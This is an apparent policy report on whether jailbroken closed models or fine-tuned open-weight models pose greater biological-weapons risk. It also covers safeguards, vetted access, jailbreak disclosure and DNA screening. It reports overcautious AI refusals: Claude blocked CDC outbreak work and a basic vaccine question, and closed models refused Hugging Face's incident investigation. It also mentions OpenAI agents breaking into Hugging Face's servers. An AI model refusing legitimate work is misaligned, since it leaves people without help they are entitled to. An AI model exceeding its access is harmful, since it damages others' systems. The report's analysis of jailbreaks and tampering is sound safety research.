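Both studies used small models that are now old. *TamperBench*, from Hossain and colleagues, is a newer toolkit for comparing tampering methods and defences, and it measures models' general ability as well as harmful answers. But no study appears to have repeated the comparison between prompts and fine-tuning on a current frontier model. For a closed model, only the developer could run the full comparison, because outsiders don't have the weights.

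### How far behind are open-weight models?

The comparison across models depends first on how much weaker the open-weight ones are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been an average of four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and seven points.

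*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, based on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

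Several other major open-weight models were about two to six months behind at release. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, so the lag behind companies' internal models may be longer.

In September 2026, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy. However, the estimate agrees with Epoch AI's.

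These figures describe the best open-weight models, which need far more hardware than most people have. On the index in Mozilla's report, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. The lag is therefore longer than four months for someone with modest equipment.

Public benchmarks may also make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that estimate, a four-month lag would be closer to eight months. The post also says the lag may be overstated, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

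#### The lag in biology

There appears to be no published estimate of the lag in hazardous biology, and the general figure may be a poor substitute because the lag varies by subject. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for an earlier open-weight model, down from six to ten in its previous tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in interpreting photographs of furniture assembly.

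Developers can also deliberately widen the lag in one subject. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept the model's general coding skills. If a developer did the same with biology, the model's general score would overstate its hazardous knowledge, at least until someone restored the missing material.

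### What decides which model gives better answers

A closed model starts with higher scores, but a jailbreak can reduce its accuracy, a loss known as the jailbreak tax. Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's refusals with almost no loss of ability. Which route gives more accurate answers therefore depends on whether the jailbreak tax is larger than the initial gap in scores between the two models.

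**Example – One gap, two rankings (invented scores)**

Suppose a closed model scores 80 on a biology test without a jailbreak, and an open-weight model scores 72 after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks lowered scores by an average of 7.7% for their strongest model and 33.1% for their weakest. A 7.7% loss would leave the closed model at about 74 (80 × 0.923), still ahead of the open-weight model, while a 33.1% loss would leave it at about 54 (80 × 0.669), well behind.

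The two models score the same when the jailbreak lowers the closed model's score by 10%, since (80 − 72) / 80 = 0.10. If a new open-weight model scores 76, the drop needed to match it falls to 5%. If the closed model's developer then releases a model that scores 90, the drop needed rises to about 16%.

Suppose answers become dangerous at a score of 70. With the smaller loss, both models exceed it, and which one scores higher matters little to someone trying to prevent misuse. With the larger loss, only the open-weight model exceeds it.

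The smaller loss is probably more realistic for short questions to a leading model, because the strongest models lose the least. That would usually leave the closed model slightly ahead. But in Zhu and colleagues' preliminary test, the average loss on long tasks was 40%, which would reduce a score of 80 to 48. The fine-tuned model could then be more useful if it is good at long tasks, but a score on short questions doesn't show whether it is.

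The example also assumes that a jailbreak gets past the closed model's safeguards. FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for two of the leading models, although more skilled or persistent testers might. An accuracy score therefore measures how serious a breach would be without accounting for its likelihood.

#### The nearest real comparison

The closest published test is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, in which Wallace and colleagues compared a fine-tuned version of the open-weight model with a helpful-only version of o3. They used the helpful-only o3 as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting up harmful requests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored lower on most of OpenAI's biology tests and about the same on SecureBio's.

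The comparison favours o3, the closed model, because the study tested a helpful-only version, which avoids the loss of accuracy that a jailbreak can cause. Where the two models were nearly level, even a small loss would have put o3 behind. The study did not jailbreak o3, so it did not measure that loss.

The gap in general ability between the two models was fairly typical. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147.3 and gpt-oss at 140.8, a gap of 6.5 points, compared with an average of eight in 2026. The result may therefore be a rough guide to other pairs of models, but it comes from only one pair, and OpenAI had reduced the biology data used to train gpt-oss.

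Open-weight models have also since caught up with o3. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148.2 on the same index, and its difference from o3 is well within the margin of error. Although the index doesn't measure hazardous biology, this result means there is little reassurance now in finding that the best fine-tuned open-weight model was weaker than o3 in August 2025.

No study appears to have compared the two routes directly by giving a jailbroken closed frontier model, with its safeguards switched on, and a fine-tuned open-weight model the same biology tasks and the same grader. There also appears to be no trial in which people used the two kinds of model for the same laboratory work. Any statement about which route currently gives more help is therefore an inference from separate tests.

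### What a defender can see and undo

The two routes differ much more clearly in what defenders can do than in the quality of the answers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could detect the scientists it later blocked partly because its models run on systems it oversees.

The table describes the situation a developer or regulator faces with a hosted closed model, which users can access only through the developer's service, and with an open-weight model that users have downloaded.

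| | Jailbreak of a closed model | Fine-tuning of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is exposed? | Potentially the strongest released model, with some loss of accuracy | Usually a model some months behind, with little loss of accuracy |
| Who can observe the use? | The developer, through logs and account monitoring | Whoever runs the model |
| Can the developer patch the hole? | Yes, for every user at once, after discovering it | No. A later version may be safer, but existing copies don't change |
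| Can the developer withdraw access? | Yes, though a banned user may return under another identity | No |
| How strong is the evidence that safeguards fail? | Strong for some models. For the best defended, it depends on the tester's skill and time | Strong. Hossain and colleagues undid the refusals of all 21 models they tested |
| How strong is the evidence on remaining ability? | Moderate. Zhu and colleagues tested five models from one company, mostly on short questions | Moderate for gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues tested thoroughly. Weak for the larger models released since |
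| What is known about help to a person? | Little. The main laboratory trial used mid-2025 models without classifiers | Very little. No comparable trial appears to exist |

The two columns are less separate in practice, because the largest open-weight models need so much hardware that many people use them through a hosting company. That company can keep logs, add classifiers and close accounts, just as a closed model's developer can. These protections apply only to its own service, so a customer who wants to avoid them can move to another host.

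A closed model could also end up in the right-hand column if someone stole its weights. The developer could not observe, patch or withdraw the stolen copy, and the thief would have a model with no lag. The case for treating a closed model as controllable therefore depends partly on the security of its weights.

The table describes what developers are able to do, and they differ widely in how much of it they actually do.

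### The case that open weights are the larger lasting risk

The main argument against releasing very capable open-weight models is that nobody can take them back, and later improvements in fine-tuning may make existing copies more dangerous than anyone expected at release.

Anthropic has consistently argued that open-weight models lack adequate safeguards and could help people misuse biotechnology or carry out cyberattacks, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, another critic, Papadatos, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

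In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models. @IT reports that OpenAI also signed and that the number of signatories reached 235 within days. Anthropic was not among them. The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks" but argue that open models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix weaknesses.

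Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones that compete with them.

The signatories' best example comes from cybersecurity. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, closed models refused to help the company investigate because they misclassified its work as an attack, so it used an open-weight model instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems which stop one attack can help prevent millions more. Papadatos called this overstated, since criminals can change their methods within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

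The argument about defence is weaker in biology. A company can install a software fix within hours of finding a flaw, but a new vaccine takes much longer to develop, test and distribute. Open-weight models still have a protective use in biology, because virologists can turn to them when a closed model blocks their legitimate questions.

Another reply is that making a biological or nuclear weapon involves far greater practical obstacles than attacking software. Active Site's laboratory trial partly supports this, since few participants completed the core tasks with or without models. But someone using a jailbroken closed model faces the same obstacles, so they suggest that the overall risk is lower, but not that open weights add less of it.

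### The case that closed frontier models are the larger risk

The argument for concentrating on closed models is that new dangerous abilities will probably appear there first. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Hossain and colleagues note that leading closed developers have also warned that their models may be crossing dangerous thresholds.

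The strongest models also lose the least ability when jailbroken. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These findings suggest that a closed model could give a skilled attacker help that no open-weight model can yet provide.

This case has less explicit support than the one against open weights. Researchers and agencies have reported these findings as test results and have not used them to argue that closed models are the larger risk. Some government policy does prioritize closed models. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

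The strength of the argument depends on how many people could exploit a closed model and for how long. A jailbreak that takes specialists many hours to find, and that the developer fixes within days, lets few people exploit a strong model, and only briefly. One that circulates publicly and goes unnoticed for months is a much larger problem. Published tests measure how hard jailbreaks are to find but show little about how long they keep working in real use.

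### Known weapons and new ones

Each case is stronger for a different kind of weapon. For known weapons, open weights are probably the larger lasting risk. The level of knowledge a model needs to help someone make a known weapon doesn't rise when better models appear. Once open-weight models reach that level, anyone with a copy has permanent access to that help, and safeguards on closed models can prevent only the additional harm that a stronger model would make possible.

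That point may be close. Claude Fable 5.1 had classifiers that blocked many biology requests. Since 4 November 2026, anyone has been able to download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index. No published test appears to have shown whether Kimi K3.1 Pro would also match it on hazardous biology after fine-tuning.

For novel weapons, closed frontier models are probably the greater concern, because the first models able to help an expert design one would most likely be closed. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months in biology, as they do in general, strong safeguards on those first models would give governments and other developers about that long to prepare before an open-weight model could do the same.

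Moonshot's release policy would preserve some of that time but not set a lasting limit. The company says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Such a rule compares a new model with the best existing one, so each advance by a closed model raises the level of capability acceptable in an open-weight release. Even if Moonshot applied the same rule to biology, it could eventually publish a model able to help design a novel weapon, as long as a closed model could already do so.

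## What follows for safeguards, releases and rules?

Developers can tighten a closed model's safeguards at any time, but they lose that option with an open-weight model once they release it. The two kinds of model therefore need different rules. Controls outside the model, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, can help against misuse of either kind.

### Layers for closed models

Layered screening works best when the layers fail for different reasons. A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals may still trigger a classifier, and one that gets past both leaves a record that the developer can use to trace the account. The developer can also choose how to respond when a layer detects something.

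When a request triggers the classifier, one option is to pass it to a weaker model, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes. A user who asked a harmless question still gets a reply, though perhaps a worse one. This approach is only as safe as the weaker model, which has its own safeguards but may also be vulnerable to jailbreaks.

Anthropic has also restricted whole accounts to weaker models. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that after Anthropic found scientists using Claude for potentially dangerous biology, it banned some accounts, limited suspicious ones to older models and blocked regional proxy networks. Limiting an account is milder than banning it, so a developer can reasonably do it on weaker evidence. The limit may also make jailbreaks less useful, since Zhu and colleagues found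 that Anthropic's weaker models lost more of their accuracy under a jailbreak.

Closing an account does little if its owner can open another or move to a competitor. Identity checks make it harder to open a new account, and sharing information between companies makes it harder to switch. Anthropic told government authorities and other companies what it had found, according to Leong.

### The cost of blocking too much

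Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's safeguards interfered with the work of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to use information about a pathogen while responding to a hantavirus outbreak. The article does not name the Claude model, describe the blocked requests or estimate the delay.

The hantavirus outbreak was probably the one reported in the Los Angeles Times' *'The CDC is not even a player.'* (2026), which began on a cruise ship in April 2026 and had killed three people by early May. *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a post by the user pell that May, describes asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. A filter paused the chat and offered to continue it with an older model. We can't tell from one user's post how often this happened, but the question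 was broad, and any student might ask it.

Hantavirus does not spread easily between people, so the delay may have done little harm. The same delay could do much more harm with a virus that spreads quickly.

Anthropic says it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it. Health workers should now get more help with clinical tasks, but requests for professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

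These changes do not resolve the CDC case. Claude Fable 5 came out in June, so the researchers were probably using an earlier model, and some of the work needed in an outbreak is still in the blocked categories.

An average block rate can hide a much higher rate in one field. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch. If one session in a hundred involved biology, the classifier could block every one of them and add only one percentage point to the average.

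OpenAI, by contrast, has leaned towards fewer refusals. According to The Decoder, its executives told staff that models should not refuse too often because this would block health researchers. Some users then received dangerous answers. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction for some researchers". To judge which policy is better, an outsider would need to know how often each company's safeguards miss dangerous requests and block legitimate ones when tested on the same set of requests.

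### Trusted access for vetted scientists

OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for customers it has checked, under two levels of trusted access. The first gives approved organisations fewer restrictions on its ordinary models, and the second gives them access to GPT-Rosalind. The second level has been open to eligible organisations worldwide since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

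OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for the first level. Applicants must prove who they are, who employs them and that they have authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The contract covers channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them at its discretion.

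The terms on insiders matter because good credentials don't rule out a harmful purpose, as Anthropic's biology cases suggest. A developer that relaxes its classifiers for an institution still needs to monitor how the institution's staff use the model.

Some biosecurity specialists want much wider restrictions. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that companies should restrict a broader range of biological information to approved users, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, would limit the most capable biology tools to trusted researchers. He told The New York Times that the US must deny these tools to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea because those countries continue to develop biological weapons (*Anthropic says it blocked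 possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

The main objection to vetting is that it favours large, established institutions. A scientist at a small laboratory may have a good reason to use the model but no compliance office to complete the paperwork. Scientists in countries that the developer or its government distrusts may have no way to qualify. Scientists who are excluded lose more of the model's help as the restrictions on ordinary users widen.

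Researchers also need access before an outbreak, because applying during one could delay their work. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme partly addresses this by offering US federal agencies early access to GPT-Rosalind and sponsoring access for vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*). Anthropic was slower to open its strongest models to biologists. When it published *Expanding support for scientists*, it still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its Opus models, but it has since worked with the US government to set up a biology access programme for its Mythos models.

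### Deciding before an open-weight release

Developers can't take back an open-weight release, so when deciding whether to publish the weights, they have to assume that attackers will remove the model's refusals and improve the model where they can.

This is the argument for testing, before release, the most dangerous version of a model that a well-resourced attacker could make, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. If the fine-tuned version is too capable, the developer can still keep the weights private and offer the model as a hosted service, or filter the training data and retrain it.

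Such a test gives only a minimum estimate of what a model can do, so a release rule needs a safety margin between the measured score and the level considered dangerous. The size of that margin is a matter of judgement, because no published trial links a benchmark score to a person's chance of making a weapon.

Developers may also compare the fine-tuned model with those already available. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one denies it to legitimate users while barely hindering attackers. This argument is sound for a single release but, as Wallace and colleagues warned, can fail over a series of releases.

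**Example – Four small steps (invented scores)**

Suppose specialists judge that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70 on a biology test, and the best open-weight model scores 58 after fine-tuning. Suppose also that every developer agrees to release a model only if it scores no more than three points above the best one available.

Four developers then release models that score 61, 64, 67 and 70. All four follow the rule, and none adds more than three points, but the last model is dangerous. If the developers had also agreed on a fixed limit of 65, the third model would have exceeded it, and the limit would have left a five-point margin in case fine-tuning methods improved.

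*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies' safety policies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which it warned could weaken standards collectively over time.

A fixed limit solves this only while every developer keeps to it. Once one company releases a model above the limit, the others can fairly argue that holding back achieves less than it did before. The comparison is still useful then, because it shows how much a further release would add. But it should not justify a release by itself, because one careless developer would then set the standard for all the others.

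The comparison also has to cover more than scores, because a new model that matches an existing one but runs on much cheaper hardware gives more people access to the same knowledge.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Companies report their safeguards in ways that are hard to compare. In June 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The paper makes seven recommendations for such a standard. The table pairs each recommendation with a case that shows why it is needed.

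| Recommendation | A case that illustrates the need |
|---|---|
| Report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, with the rate of false refusals | FAR.AI's ranking does not measure false refusals |
| Report in a standard way how easily safeguards can be bypassed and how well the model performs when they are | FAR.AI measured the first and Zhu and colleagues the second, but on different models |
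| Report on each major version of the service, not once per model | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have the same weights but refuse at different rates |
| State how safeguards will get stronger as a model becomes more helpful within one capability level | OpenAI rated both GPT-5 and the later GPT-5.6 as High |
| Report how the company reassesses its safeguards after new findings | SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused without its classifiers |
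| Offer trusted access to vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable | Claude Fable 5 blocks professional virology |
| Add other oversight where such a programme relaxes the model's restrictions | The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists |

The second recommendation would do most to improve the evidence on jailbreaks. A regulator needs to know how easily a model can be jailbroken and how well it performs once jailbroken, with both measured on the same requests and preferably with the same jailbreaks.

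Publishing how easily each model's safeguards can be bypassed could direct attackers to the weakest model. Companies can reduce that risk by fixing known weaknesses first and by publishing the success rates and costs of attacks without the methods. Attackers can also test several models themselves, so secrecy probably does more to protect a developer's reputation than to protect a weak model.

GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly examine the model and its immediate safeguards, and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It sketches how results for all the layers could be combined into "safeguard levels", each judged against different kinds of attacker. This is a framework for developing a standard, and the hard part of deciding what level is good enough remains. Timm and colleagues have proposed a pass mark in FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, but only for resistance to known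 or easily discovered jailbreaks.

### Reporting jailbreaks safely

Outside researchers who find a serious jailbreak often have no good way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that many companies have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks, that those with one usually require a broad confidentiality agreement, and that each company grades the severity of reports by its own unpublished criteria.

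OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay researchers to report weaknesses in their models related to chemical and biological weapons. Researchers must first be accepted and must agree not to disclose their findings without permission. Anthropic's restriction applies even after the company has fixed the problem. It is unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

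Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google has argued that such problems take long-term work across several disciplines and don't suit a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

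They want developers to make four changes now:

- limit confidentiality agreements to harmful answers and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix and can warn governments and other affected companies
- publish the criteria for a serious jailbreak, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert
- accept reports all year round, for every major type of harm
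- regularly share jailbreak data and defences with other developers.

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would check each sender's identity, grade the jailbreak by a common standard, and notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Researchers would keep the details private for a limited period while the companies fixed the problem. The clearinghouse would then help the researchers publish, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how long each company took.

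This is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

The proposed clearinghouse would be a valuable target for theft, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models and examples of the dangerous answers those jailbreaks produced. It would need strict limits on what it stored and who could see it. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how they treat outside findings. Still, under the present system, some researchers must either stay silent or post a working jailbreak in public.

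The need extends even to well-defended models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models on which FAR.AI had found none.

Reporting a vulnerability helps less with open-weight models, because a fix will not reach existing copies. Keeping the vulnerability confidential for a period also achieves little when anyone with a copy can remove the model's refusals.

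### What the law requires

The EU has the more detailed rules on chemical and biological misuse. Its AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

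Developers who sign that chapter must assess four kinds of risk for every such model, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must define in advance how much risk they will accept, evaluate the model against that limit, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. Their safeguards must withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the model is released.

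These duties also apply to models with open weights. The Act excuses open-source developers from some documentation requirements, but not if their model has systemic risk. A developer who signs the code therefore has to consider fine-tuning before releasing the weights of a very large model. The code does not prescribe a test like OpenAI's or set a maximum score, so its effect depends largely on how strictly the AI Office reviews the developer's own assessment.

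California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from other sources, so it is close to the concept of uplift.

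The California law has no exemption for open weights, but it does not require a fine-tuning test either. Its revenue threshold also exempts smaller companies from its main duties, even if they publish a very capable model. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too.

None of these state laws requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A company can therefore comply with these laws by following a weak plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies' frameworks use noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

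The US government has also intervened without such a law. It restricted Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, which ARI describes as in effect a licensing scheme. Such restrictions can work on a hosted model after release, as the temporary controls on Claude Fable 5 showed. For an open-weight model, the government would have to act before the developer published the weights.

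### Screening DNA orders

Some protection does not depend on the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, stresses that measures across society need to complement technical safeguards. For biology, the most important such measure is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which companies make to a sequence the customer supplies.

The company compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If either check raises a concern, a specialist can ask for more information or refuse the order. These checks work the same way whether the customer got help from a jailbroken closed model, a fine-tuned open-weight one or a textbook, and even a customer with perfect instructions still needs the material.

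The check is becoming more important as other obstacles shrink. Anthropic notes that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and readily available laboratory equipment have made materials less of a bottleneck, while AI models make know-how easier to acquire.

A 2024 US federal framework required government-funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that screen orders, but it did not bind other buyers. A presidential order in May 2025 called for a revised version. In September 2026, Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps that Anthropic's biology cases had exposed. Legally requiring every supplier to screen would be more useful than setting conditions for some customers, because a buyer who wants to avoid screening can choose a supplier that doesn't do it.

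AI models could also weaken the screening. Comparison with known threats is less reliable for new designs, and a model might help someone defeat the check, which is why SecureBio's benchmark exists. Developers can add an earlier check to models that design biological sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists screening both prompts and generated sequences among the safeguards developers have tried. But users of an open-weight design model can skip this earlier check, which again leaves only the supplier's.

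DNA screening does not protect against chemical weapons. The nearest equivalent is restricting the sale and export of the chemicals used to make them, which many countries already do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
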